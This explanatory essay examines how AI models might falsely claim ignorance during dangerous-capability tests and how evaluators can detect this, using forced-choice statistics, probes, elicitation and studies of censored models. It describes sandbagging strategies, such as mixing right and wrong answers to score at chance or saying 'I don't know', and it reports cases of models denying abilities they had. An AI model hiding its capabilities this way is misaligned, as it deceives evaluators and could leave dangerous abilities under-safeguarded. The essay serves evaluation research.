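# False claims of ignorance by AI models in dangerous-capability tests: how they could hide abilities and how to test for them

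## What counts as a false claim of ignorance

A false claim of ignorance is an AI model's statement that it does not know or cannot do something, when testers can show otherwise. Such statements matter most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as by growing a dangerous virus or attacking a computer network.

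Suppose a new language model does as well as any specialist on a test of everyday laboratory methods but answers "I don't know" to most questions on a test about dangerous pathogens. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, has two such tests, built on the same pattern: the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. In April 2026 it gave both to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 56% on general methods and 65% on pathogens and beat every human expert on each. The hypothetical model's results would look odd next to those scores, but its "I don't know" answers could be true, because the developer might have kept pathogen research out of the training data.

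### What depends on the score

A dangerous-capability evaluation may be a written exam, a task that the model carries out with software tools, or a long conversation with specialists. The developer compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand. Anthropic has two for chemistry and biology. A model at "CB-1" could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at "CB-2" could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two places that model at CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2. The general public gets Fable, whose safeguards block risky biology requests, and only vetted users get Mythos. Such safeguards also hinder honest users. Anthropic concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that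 the earlier Fable 5 is unusable for professional biology research because virology and toxicology requests are diverted to another model.

A high score can also delay the developer's own work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests of an upcoming model, Astra, it could not rule out "Critical" ability in cyberattack, its highest level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in training its latest models and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold, though a separate security incident had contributed to both decisions. If Astra had scored low, the tests would have given OpenAI no reason for any of these steps. Taylor,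 Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that a model that hides a dangerous ability could reach the public with fewer safeguards than it needs.

### Sandbagging, and four ways of scoring low

Sandbagging is the usual name for doing badly on purpose. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *AI Sandbagging*, define it as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation", and add that either the developer or the model itself may have the incentive to underperform. A model that scores low because it is weak in the subject is not being strategic, so it is not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues use the word for any model that conceals its true capabilities, and they acknowledge that their own test models, which were trained to underperform, are an imperfect proxy for models that do so strategically. The narrower definition is more useful for judging a claim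 of ignorance, because it separates whether a model knows something from why it says it doesn't.

A model can lose the mark on a question in four ways. For example, an exam question might describe a cell culture that shows no sign of infection after a technician has added a virus. The right answer is that repeated thawing had spoiled the virus stock.

| Response | What the model might write | What is false, if the model knows the answer |
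|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "The incubator was too warm." | A statement about the world |
| Open refusal | "I won't help with work on this virus." | Nothing |
| Claim of ignorance | "I don't know what went wrong." | A statement about the model itself |
| Thinner answer | "Check the cells, the medium and the virus stock." | Nothing, but the useful part is missing |

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 benchmarks for misleading output by what the output misrepresents. They found that 42% covered claims about the world, while few covered models' claims about their own abilities, the category in which they put sandbagging.

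Real responses also blur these categories. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often gave the thinner answer, keeping to high-level concepts and withholding practical detail. On some protein-design tasks, the model said it couldn't help and then named correct tools. The phrase "I can't" is itself ambiguous, since people use it both for inability and for polite unwillingness. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Cannot or Should Not?*, which catalogues 16 kinds of refusal. Their "cannot" group includes missing skills, missing information and questions that make no sense. They concluded that no set of categories could separate every case. For example, a text-only model that turns down a request for an explicit picture both cannot and should not comply. They count all of these as refusals, but for judging honesty it is safer to use "refusal" only for an open "I won't",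 which makes no claim about what the model knows.

Models rarely claim inability in response to plainly harmful requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the reasons the models gave for not complying. The models cited ethics in 70% of cases, gave no reason in 23%, and cited the developer's rules in about 6%. They claimed inability, which covers missing tools as well as missing knowledge, in only 1%. That figure may not hold for virology exam questions, since many of them read like ordinary science. But it does suggest that most models don't ordinarily refuse by repeatedly answering "I don't know."

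### When a false claim is strategic

A false claim of ignorance is strategic if the model has the knowledge but denies having it to avoid the consequences of a good score.

The low score is in dispute, so an evaluator who wants to show that the model has the knowledge needs right answers from the same model in other circumstances. *Propensities Please* (2026), a study of how to expose models that hide their behaviour from testers, notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is relative to a capability that may be unknown. The model might answer correctly when the question is worded casually, a method that *Playing Dumb* tries on biosecurity questions, or after someone has removed its training to refuse. One right answer proves little on a test with four options, where blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, but thirty out of forty is hard to explain by luck. The answers must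 also be about the subject the model claimed not to know. In the invented case above, the high score on laboratory methods makes knowledge of pathogens more likely but does not establish it.

The denial is visible in the transcript. Li and colleagues had two people classify a sample of 100 responses, and they agreed every time on the reason the model had given. A language model used as an automatic judge matched the human label in 72 of 77 cases of non-compliance. Most of the doubtful cases are responses like "I can't help with that", which a follow-up question may clarify.

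Motive is much harder to establish. Shi and colleagues call deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects the misleading output on that basis. One way to look for such evidence is to change only the incentive. In *Propensities Please*, the experimenters gave models harmless questions with or without a note that presented them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation and warned that models scoring above a ceiling would have the capability removed. They counted only questions that the same model had answered correctly without the note, so a fall in accuracy would point to the note rather than to missing knowledge. The design suits wrong answers better than claims of ignorance, because the experimenters excluded runs in which the model submitted no answer, and a model that switched to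 "I don't know" might therefore not be counted.

The chain of thought, the working text that many models write before they answer, can also provide evidence. A line there about avoiding restrictions would be strong evidence of motive, but the lack of one is weak evidence of innocence and is getting weaker. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but the company also rates the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling its reasoning text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Shi and colleagues list two further approaches: checking whether a model's actions match its stated intentions, and examining its internal workings for a gap between what it represents as true and what it writes.

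A model may also hide what it knows because someone else wants it to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, points out that the models in the founding study of sandbagging were told to answer dangerous questions wrongly. Obeying such an instruction shows that a model can hide what it knows, but not that it would do so unprompted. A dishonest developer could still exploit the ability.

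Motive is the condition that matters least in choosing safeguards. If a model knows how to handle a dangerous pathogen, the safeguards have to fit that knowledge, whatever made the model deny it. Motive matters more in deciding how far to trust the model's other test results and what kind of retraining might help.

### Innocent explanations

The simplest innocent explanation for a claim of ignorance is that the model does not know the answer. The knowledge may be rare, as in SecureBio's World Class Biology test, which has 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. Developers can also deliberately leave hazardous material out of the training data. Erasing knowledge after training is less reliable. Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow "unlearning" methods may leave a dangerous capability in place and instead train the model to underperform. The model's "I don't know" would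 then be false, although nobody intended it to be.

A model may also claim ignorance because it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. An overcautious model will say "I don't know" to questions it would have answered correctly, and the degree of caution varies between versions. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. The calibration studies that Shi and colleagues cite weaken this as a general explanation of false ignorance, because they find that models are systematically overconfident. Poor calibration alone also wouldn't explain caution that appears only on questions about pathogens.

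Refusal training may cause some false claims of ignorance. Developers teach models to decline certain requests by showing them examples or rewarding them for declining, and a trained model can then say "I can't" when "I won't" would be accurate. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes a model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that said it could draw a cat out of text characters but denied having any such ability when the subject was a bomb. The denial was false, but nothing indicated that the model was trying to achieve a particular result. According to Taylor and colleagues, training to reduce refusals could generalise to hidden underperformance if it addresses only explicit refusals.

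The test may also be at fault. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test includes images, and a model that receives only the text will truthfully say that it can't tell what the picture shows. Other tests can underestimate a model's abilities because they leave out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked such techniques, although it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

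These explanations imply different behavior from the model that claimed not to know about pathogens. If the knowledge was never in the training data, rewording the questions should not bring it out. If the model is overcautious, it should do well once it has to pick an option. If refusal training is the cause, the model should deny knowledge more often on topics that sound more harmful, in ordinary conversation as well as in tests. If the test is faulty, other models should also do badly on the same questions. Only a strategic denial should depend on what the model has reason to believe will happen if it scores high.

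### Terms for the tests

Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show the most it can do, such as a better prompt, extra attempts or further training. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for AI must use methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Evaluators sometimes get a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no outside filters and no learned habit of refusing, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Another elicitation method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. If a handful of worked answers raises the model's score by more than learning from them could plausibly explain, the model probably had the ability already.

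To test such methods, researchers need models they already know the truth about. They use model organisms, which are models deliberately given an unwanted behaviour. One common kind is the password-locked model, trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a set string of characters. Experimenters can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there. Taylor and colleagues required their sandbagging models to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, and did not allow the password to hint at the answers.

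Other methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. The most common kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total is treated as a sign of, for example, deception. Researchers often report how well a probe works as an AUROC. For a deception probe, this is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher total than a randomly chosen honest one. With 100 false claims of ignorance and 100 honest ones, there are 10,000 pairs to compare. If the false claim has the higher total in 8,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.8. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

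To interpret a single flagged answer, an evaluator needs to know the detector's false-positive rate (the share of honest answers it wrongly flags at the chosen cut-off), not just that its AUROC is good. Suppose a model gives 1,000 honest "I don't know" answers and 10 false ones. A detector that catches all 10 with a false-positive rate of 5% will also flag 50 honest answers, so only one flag in six is right.

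## Why "I don't know" leaves less evidence than a wrong answer

A test score alone can sometimes show that the test-taker knew the right answers. Psychologists have used this for decades in symptom validity testing, a method for exposing people who fake deafness or memory loss. The method only works if the person chooses an answer, so it is far more useful against a model that picks wrong options than against one that writes "I don't know".

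### How psychologists detect feigned ignorance

In a forced-choice test, the examiner asks a series of questions, each with two equally plausible answers, and the person must pick one, guessing if they don't know. Someone who doesn't know the answers will get about half of them right, so someone who gets far fewer right has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) traces forced-choice testing to the assessment of doubtful hearing problems. *Symptom validity assessment in European countries* (Merten, Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) dates the first such tests to the United States in the 1960s, and says that a 1983 paper by Pankratz is usually credited with introducing them for memory complaints. Forensic examiners have since used them in murder cases. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* (Zago, Piacquadio and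 colleagues, 2019) describes a man charged with killing his wife who recalled four words from a list of 20 unaided, but recognised only three when choosing between two alternatives for each word, where guessing would have got about ten right.

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes the closest human parallel to a model that claims ignorance. A 41-year-old theft suspect answered "I do not know" to everything, including single-digit sums. Tsuji, who was examining him for the court, suspected he was pretending but needed proof, so he laid out two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The man pointed to the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who couldn't tell the difference would get ten in a row wrong only about once in 1,024 attempts. Tsuji also considered offering "I do not know" as a third option, but warned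 that many people would choose it, which would make it hard to tell pretence from real ignorance. A language model can give that same answer whenever a test lets it reply in its own words.

The probabilities are exact but easy to misread. Jelicic reports on a Dutch murder suspect who claimed to remember nothing of the stabbing and got 14 of 20 questions about it wrong. Someone who was purely guessing would do that badly slightly less than 6% of the time. Jelicic then says the chance that the amnesia was genuine was less than 6%, which doesn't follow. The 6% is the share of honest guessers who would score that low (the false-positive rate), not the share of low scorers who are honest.

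The method also misses many fakers. In *Symptom validity testing of feigned amnesia for a mock crime* (2004), 59% of 39 students who pretended to have forgotten a staged crime scored below chance, as did 40% of 20 students in *Symptom validity testing of feigned dissociative disorder* (2002). Using more than one test helps. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) compared three such tests on 1,032 people with alleged injuries or chronic pain and found more below-chance results with several tests than with one.

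How well the test works depends heavily on whether the faker understands it. In *Resistance to coaching in forced-choice testing* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2018), students searched a terrorist's flat in virtual reality and then denied having been there. On 20 two-option questions about the flat, the total score exposed 48% of the liars. It exposed 90% of those who said they had avoided the right answers, but only 23% of those who had mixed right and wrong ones. Another group of liars first read a note, supposedly from their lawyer, explaining that the test identifies liars by their wrong answers. All 26 of them mixed their answers, and the total score exposed two. A language model trained on published psychology may already be able to use this strategy, so the second group is probably the better guide to how a model would answer.

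A longer test doesn't solve this problem. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, asked people to fake red-green colour blindness and analysed the 73 who deliberately mixed right and wrong answers. In the standard 100-trial version of the test, the total score separated them from simulated guessers with an AUROC of only 0.53. Counting how often a person switched between right and wrong answers raised this to 0.69, because people who try to look random switch too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. An evaluator can't assume that a model will do the same, especially if each question goes into a fresh conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answers.

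### A 200-question example

Suppose a dangerous-capability test has 200 questions with four options each, and a model knows 160 of the answers. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) sets out the arithmetic of guessing for hearing tests, and the same arithmetic applies here. Someone who guesses on *n* questions, with probability *p* of being right on each, can expect *n* × *p* right answers. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically stray from that average, is √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)). For 200 guesses among four options, the expected score is 50 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 6.1.

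If the model avoids the right answer on the 160 questions it knows and guesses on the other 40, it will get about 10 right. That is about 6.5 standard deviations below the average for blind guessing, which would produce a score that low less than once in a trillion tests.

Now suppose the model says "I don't know" to the same 160 questions and guesses on the other 40. It again gets about 10 right, but out of 40 attempts, which is the score expected by chance. Counting the unanswered questions as wrong would make the score about 10 out of 200, the same as for the model that avoided the right answers. But a model that honestly didn't know those 160 answers would get that score too, so it wouldn't be evidence that the model was hiding what it knew.

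| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as well as it can | 170 | 30 | 0 | Far above chance |
| Avoids all 160 known answers | 10 | 190 | 0 | Far below chance |
| Gives 40 of the known answers and avoids 120 | 50 | 150 | 0 | At chance |
| Gives 60 of the known answers and avoids 100 | 70 | 130 | 0 | Above chance |
| Says "I don't know" to all 160 | 10 | 30 | 160 | At chance on the 40 it tried |

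The third and fourth rows show the model's version of mixing. With 70 right answers, it looks like a weaker model that knows about 27 of the answers and guesses the rest. Symptom validity testing can't distinguish the two, because 70 out of 200 isn't below chance. An evaluator also can't assume that a model will choose the crude strategy in the second row. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), small models told to perform like a much weaker model never scored significantly below chance.

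Avoiding known answers is also harder to detect when each question has more options. With two options per question, a model that avoided its 160 known answers would score 11.3 standard deviations below chance. With ten options, it would score only 3.8 below, because a guesser would get just 20 right, which leaves less room to score below chance. Short tests also leave little room. By Steffens and colleagues' figures, only a score of zero or one on 20 four-option questions would count as significantly low.

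Steffens and colleagues point out that a very low score can also come from a systematic error by the equipment, the examiner or the listener. With a language model, the likely causes would be a faulty answer key or software that misreads the chosen letter. Tempting wrong options could also lower the score, since a model with partial knowledge may choose them more often than a guesser would. To guard against this in Jelicic's murder case, ten psychologists tried to pick the most plausible answer to each of 25 draft questions. Their choices led to the removal of five questions whose options weren't equally plausible.

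### What the model has to work out

To miss a question reliably, a model has to work out which option is right. If it guesses at random among four options, it will be right about a quarter of the time and score at chance instead of below it. But to write "I don't know", it only has to notice that the question is about, say, a dangerous virus.

If a model keeps avoiding the right answer, something in its processing must distinguish that answer from the others, and an evaluator might find this in the model's activations. If the model declines to answer instead, the activations may show only the topic and the decision to decline. As a loose parallel in people, *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* notes that feigning a poor performance may take considerable mental effort.

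But a model may compute more than it needs. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) gives a hand-picked example in which the secret word "gold" showed up strongly inside a model that was refusing to reveal it, although that model had also learned to give hints about the word. So the argument gives a reason to expect weaker traces when a model declines, but there may still be traces to find.

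### Why a false "I don't know" looks like good behaviour

Anyone with the answer key can spot a wrong answer, whatever caused it, and a run of wrong answers in a subject the model ought to manage gives the developer a reason to investigate. The key can't show whether "I don't know" is true, because that is a claim about what the model knows. Developers want a model to admit when it doesn't know something, and some train it to do so. A reviewer checking for invented facts would probably count "I don't know" in the model's favour. Training that rewards admissions of ignorance could also reward false ones, unless it checks what the model knows.

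Claims of ignorance are also more believable in some subjects than in others. Tsuji's suspect aroused suspicion partly because he claimed he couldn't add single digits, even though he had held several jobs and managed his own spending. A model that can't answer a question about a rare pathogen doesn't arouse the same suspicion. On SecureBio's World Class Biology test, "I don't know" would usually be the best response an honest model could give.

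### What a claim of ignorance gives away

However, claims of ignorance are easy to notice. An evaluator can count the 160 unanswered questions without any statistics and look at what they have in common. If the model declines 160 of 200 questions about pathogens but only 5 of 200 about laboratory methods, the pattern needs an explanation, though missing training data might be the reason. By contrast, the mixing model in the example gives 130 wrong answers, as an honest model of modest ability would.

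The model's score on the 40 questions it attempted is also evidence. A model that honestly declines when it is unsure should do better than chance on the questions it chooses to answer. If it gets only 10 of 40 right, its "I don't know" answers aren't separating what it knows from what it doesn't. Poor calibration could cause this, so the result justifies further testing but doesn't prove concealment. A model that hid its abilities more carefully would answer a few easy questions correctly, or decline all 200 and leave no score to examine.

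A claim of ignorance can also conflict with what the model says elsewhere. Suppose a model says it has no idea why a cell culture shows no sign of infection, but explains in another conversation that repeated thawing ruins virus stocks. The second answer makes the first hard to believe. A wrong answer can also conflict with the model's other answers, but it is easier to dismiss as an ordinary mistake, because weaker models often make scattered mistakes.

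Most importantly, the evaluator can respond to "I don't know" by telling the model to pick an option anyway, as Tsuji did with the coins. In his experience, few suspects kept refusing after some encouragement, such as being told that it was fine to be wrong. Once the model has to choose on the 160 questions, right answers show that it knew, and systematically avoiding them would put its score far below the 40 expected from guessing. The model can still avoid detection by deliberately getting about 40 right, but that is harder than declining to answer.

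Imitating a weaker model well takes skill, because the model has to miss the questions that a weaker model would miss. Orthey and colleagues' 2019 paper describes an earlier experiment in which people faked a mental impairment on puzzles that ranged from very easy to nearly impossible. Honest performance declines gradually as puzzles get harder, but the fakers scored below chance on the easy puzzles and closer to chance on the hard ones. A model that made the same mistake would reveal that it was faking, but one with a good sense of which questions a weaker model finds hard could avoid it. It would then leave the evaluator with no unanswered questions to count, no suspicious score and no obvious reason to ask anything further.

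### How the test format changes the comparison

On a strict forced-choice test, imitating a weaker model is the easier way for a model to hide its abilities. Declining to answer breaks the test's rules and is easy to notice, and deliberately missing every question it can answer produces a score too low to be explained by guessing.

If the test allows the model to decline, saying "I don't know" is an easier way to hide an ability, at least from the score, because the model doesn't have to work out the right answer or invent plausible mistakes. How well this works depends on what the evaluator records. If the report gives only the percentage correct, readers can't tell the 160 unanswered questions from wrong answers. If it lists the unanswered questions by topic, the concealment is more conspicuous than well-chosen wrong answers would be.

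Wrong answers also carry much less statistical risk when questions are open-ended. A blind guess is almost never right, so the score can't fall noticeably below chance. But a specialist who reads a wrong answer may notice that the mistake is oddly well informed, or that the reasoning was sound until the last step. "I don't know" gives the specialist nothing to examine, so it is the easier way to hide what the model knows on these questions, as long as nobody asks a follow-up question.

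## Cases in which models denied knowledge or abilities they had

The clearest false claims of ignorance come from ordinary conversations, not dangerous-capability evaluations. Whether the models denied knowledge depended on the subject of the question, and nobody had told them that a high score would have consequences. Models also give less informative answers to users who seem malicious, which is a related way of withholding information.

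### "Can't" in place of "won't"

The simplest example is in Anthropic's 2025 note *Won't vs. Can't*, where Claude 3 Sonnet said it could draw a cat in text characters but not a bomb. The researchers began the prompt with "Morality aside", told the model that it didn't have to draw anything, and asked only whether it was "physically" able to, so it is hard to read the denial as a polite refusal. When they changed the subject of the drawing, Claude said it could draw a mango, a cute puppy and a person skiing, but not death, a demonic half-starved zombie puppy or tear gas. When asked about tear gas, it denied being able to make any picture out of text characters, which its drawing of a cat disproves.

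About three quarters of the pairs the researchers tried split in this way, and they say they picked their published examples from these. They found no pair in which Claude agreed to draw the unpleasant subject but denied that it could draw the pleasant one. Random variation in the answers should have produced a few such pairs, so the pattern is probably real. The researchers suspect that the word "physically" left Claude unsure of its abilities, so the subject decided its answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, didn't deny that it could draw with text.

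Their next example is weaker. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the top project on various subjects. It listed projects about "delicious fish" and robins singing, but said it couldn't search GitHub for "rotten fish" or robins fighting. The model had no internet access, so its denials were true, and its lists were at best recalled from memory. Anthropic says the model wasn't exactly lying, but chose a narrow meaning of "search" for subjects it would rather avoid. An evaluator would find nothing false in the denials alone, and would see the problem only by comparing them with the lists the model gave for other subjects.

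The last example is a single anecdote about an early version of another Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. A researcher had spent hours watching the model operate a computer, including browsing Wikipedia. When asked in a new conversation to find photos of the researcher on the web, the model said it had no internet access. The researcher asked what would happen if it clicked on the Firefox browser. The model offered to show what would happen, then clicked on the text editor next to Firefox. In earlier conversations it had clicked on the Firefox icon correctly every time or almost every time. The wrong click may have been an accident, but the denial was false, and it concerned the kind of ability that a model needs in tests with software tools.

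Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often its models do this, or why.

### Models trained to censor

Much more data comes from Chinese models, whose developers train them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used five such models to test ways of drawing out hidden knowledge. All five are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Researchers often test these methods on model organisms, which they train to hide something, but these five models already hid knowledge when they were released.

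The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong religious movement and the Uyghurs of Xinjiang. Qwen3-32B, one of the censored models, answered each of the 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, used ten of them to tune their methods, and tested them on the other 90.

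This procedure favoured false statements over refusals. A question the model refused all five times would average 50, while one it answered falsely four times and correctly once would average 20 and so be more likely to make the list. The refusal rates in the study therefore probably understate how often these models decline to discuss sensitive subjects.

The researchers built an answer key from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability to the two smaller censored ones. It answered each question 20 times, and they kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by another model. Each censored model then answered every question ten times. An automatic judge identified which responses were refusals and which facts the other responses stated or contradicted.

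| Model | Responses that refused | Responses that contradicted a fact | Facts recovered from ten answers | Facts recovered with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 37% | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 18% | 45% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 38% | 26% | 92% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20% | 44% | 41% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19% | 44% | 40% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (uncensored) | 0% | 4% | 98% | – |

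A fact counts as recovered if the ten answers state it correctly more often than they contradict it.

### How the censored models avoided answering

False statements were much more common than refusals. For example, when the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 what restrictions on Islamic practice people had reported in Xinjiang, it replied that the government protects freedom of belief there.

The study doesn't count claims of ignorance separately. The judge called a response a refusal if it gave no information about the subject, whether it declined, changed the subject or issued a general warning. A claim to know nothing would also count as a refusal, so such claims made up at most 6% to 20% of responses, depending on the model. The closest published example comes from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smallest of the five models. Asked about restrictions on Tibetan Buddhism, it described itself as "unable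 to provide specific information at this time". This could mean either that it didn't know or that it wasn't allowed to say.

DeepSeek-R1 also often left facts out. Nearly half of its responses neither refused nor contradicted a fact, but across all its responses, it stated an average of only 15% of the facts. Even if all the stated facts came from that half, those responses would have included only about a third of the facts they could have. An evaluator who counted only refusals and false statements would miss these omissions.

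### How the researchers know that the models had the knowledge

The models sometimes gave the right answer without any special method. The researchers recovered 69% of the facts from ten ordinary answers by Qwen3-32B.

The models couldn't have learned the facts that the special methods drew out from the researchers' prompting or training examples, because none of those examples touched on the censored subjects. Training text written by a Western model might still have carried Western knowledge with it, so the researchers had the Qwen models write the examples instead, and this generally worked better.

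The knowledge was patchy, though. In the published answers about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, Qwen3-32B sometimes correctly named his wife as Liu Xia, but at other times called her Wang Jie, Zhang Lili or Zhao Weigui. It evidently knew that the authorities had put pressure on her. An honest model might well say "I don't know" when asked her name and still be able to describe what happened to her. Evidence that a model knows about a subject doesn't prove that it can answer every question on it.

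### What brought the knowledge out

Three methods worked best, and each left the models' factual knowledge as it was:

- **Plain text completion.** Chat models normally receive a conversation in a fixed format that marks who is speaking. The researchers dropped the format and gave the model an ordinary document to continue. In it, a "censored Chinese AI" dodges the question, a commentator remarks that a more objective system would have answered, and the text breaks off where that system's answer should begin.
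- **Example answers.** The researchers put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions ahead of the sensitive one. The model had written these answers itself.
- **Honesty fine-tuning.** They trained the model on conversations in which a user asks whether the previous answer was honest and the model replies truthfully.

On DeepSeek-R1, text completion raised the share of facts in a single response from 15% to 62%, and example answers raised it to 74%. The share of responses that contradicted a fact fell from 38% to 6% with text completion and 13% with example answers. The researchers tried only these two methods on the three largest models because fine-tuning them would have needed too much computing power. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, honesty fine-tuning worked best by far and raised the share of facts in a single response from 14% to 52%.

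The example answers seem to work mainly by making the conversation longer. Random chat in place of truthful answers also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more honest, and using more than 16 examples weakened the effect. The researchers suggest that models may forget their censorship training after several exchanges.

Asking for honesty was less reliable. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to act as a neutral encyclopedia and give complete information raised its refusal rate from 18% to 35%. An evaluator who tells a model to be honest and still gets a non-answer has therefore learned little about whether the model knows the answer.

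Another method, abliteration, removes the pattern of activations that normally accompanies a refusal. It cut that model's refusals to less than 1%. The share of facts in a single response rose from 14% to 25%, but the share of responses that contradicted a fact also rose, from 45% to 58%. Stopping a model from refusing can thus produce falsehoods as well as knowledge. The results might be better for questions that a model always refuses, where Casademunt and colleagues expect abliteration to remove most of the censorship, but they didn't test this.

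### What stayed hidden

No method elicited all of the facts. When given example answers, Qwen3-32B still contradicted 8% of the facts more often than it stated them, and never mentioned another 6%. After honesty fine-tuning, 37% of responses from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking still contradicted at least one fact.

The censored models may never have learned some of the missing facts, because the answer key came from a different model. The study can show that a model knew a fact by recovering it, but it can't distinguish facts that stayed hidden from facts the model didn't know. An evaluator faces the same problem when every method fails to get an answer about a pathogen.

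### Whether a model recognises its own false answers

The researchers also asked the censored models to judge their own earlier responses. This worked best when the prompt presented a response as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful responses and wrongly flagged 8% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of untruthful and truthful responses it classified correctly, was 86%. GPT-4.1 mini, which had no such censorship, reached 92% on the same responses. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached 83% but wrongly flagged 29% of its truthful responses.

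Asking a model directly whether its last response had contained inaccurate or biased statements was less effective. Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy fell to 75%, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did worse than chance, flagging about a fifth of its untruthful responses and half of its truthful ones.

Probes on the models' activations took less compute to run. The researchers trained them on true sentences about unrelated subjects, varying only whether an instruction called for accurate or inaccurate information. The probes had a balanced accuracy of 71% on Qwen3-32B, where they wrongly flagged 43% of truthful responses, and 83% on the smaller model, where they wrongly flagged 3%. All these scores exclude responses the researchers considered ambiguous, and would probably be lower if those were included.

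These results don't apply well to claims of ignorance. A model can check a false statement about Tiananmen Square against what it knows, but "I don't know" contains no claim about the subject to check. The question that worked best also told the model to mark down evasive answers that gave no information, so an honest "I don't know" could get the same mark as a false one.

### A category for feigned ignorance

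*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), a study of censored models, treats pretended ignorance as a distinct behaviour. It gives an automatic judge a list of 12 kinds of refusal, including "Feigned Ignorance/Amnesia", defined as pretending not to know well-established facts in order to avoid a subject. In one illustrative example, a model asked to explain evolution says it is drawing a blank and suggests a biology textbook.

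The category can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is, because the judge reported only whether an answer was a refusal, not which kind. The category also covers more than claims of ignorance. In another of its examples, the answer to a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 describes New Year lanterns and dumpling stalls in detail and leaves out the protests, without claiming ignorance of anything.

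García-Ferrero and colleagues used the judge's labels to find a direction in the model's activations that separated refusals from ordinary answers. They then pushed the activations away from refusal while the model was writing. On 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics, this cut the refusal rate of Qwen3-Next-80B from 92% to 24%. The model still refused 99% of a separate set of harmful requests. The 92% starting rate is far above the 6% to 20% that Casademunt and colleagues found, partly because García-Ferrero and colleagues also count propaganda and false accounts of events as refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues didn't check whether the new answers were correct, so the fall in refusals doesn't by itself show how much the model had been hiding.

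Their instructions to the judge also show why feigned ignorance is harder to identify in a dangerous-capability evaluation. They told the judge to treat ignorance of famous events as pretence, but to accept that a model might honestly be unsure about highly specialised or recent information. That rule works for Tiananmen Square, which any large model will have encountered in training. But questions about rare pathogens are highly specialised, so a judge following the same rule would accept the answers that an evaluator needs to question.

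### Saying less to a malicious user

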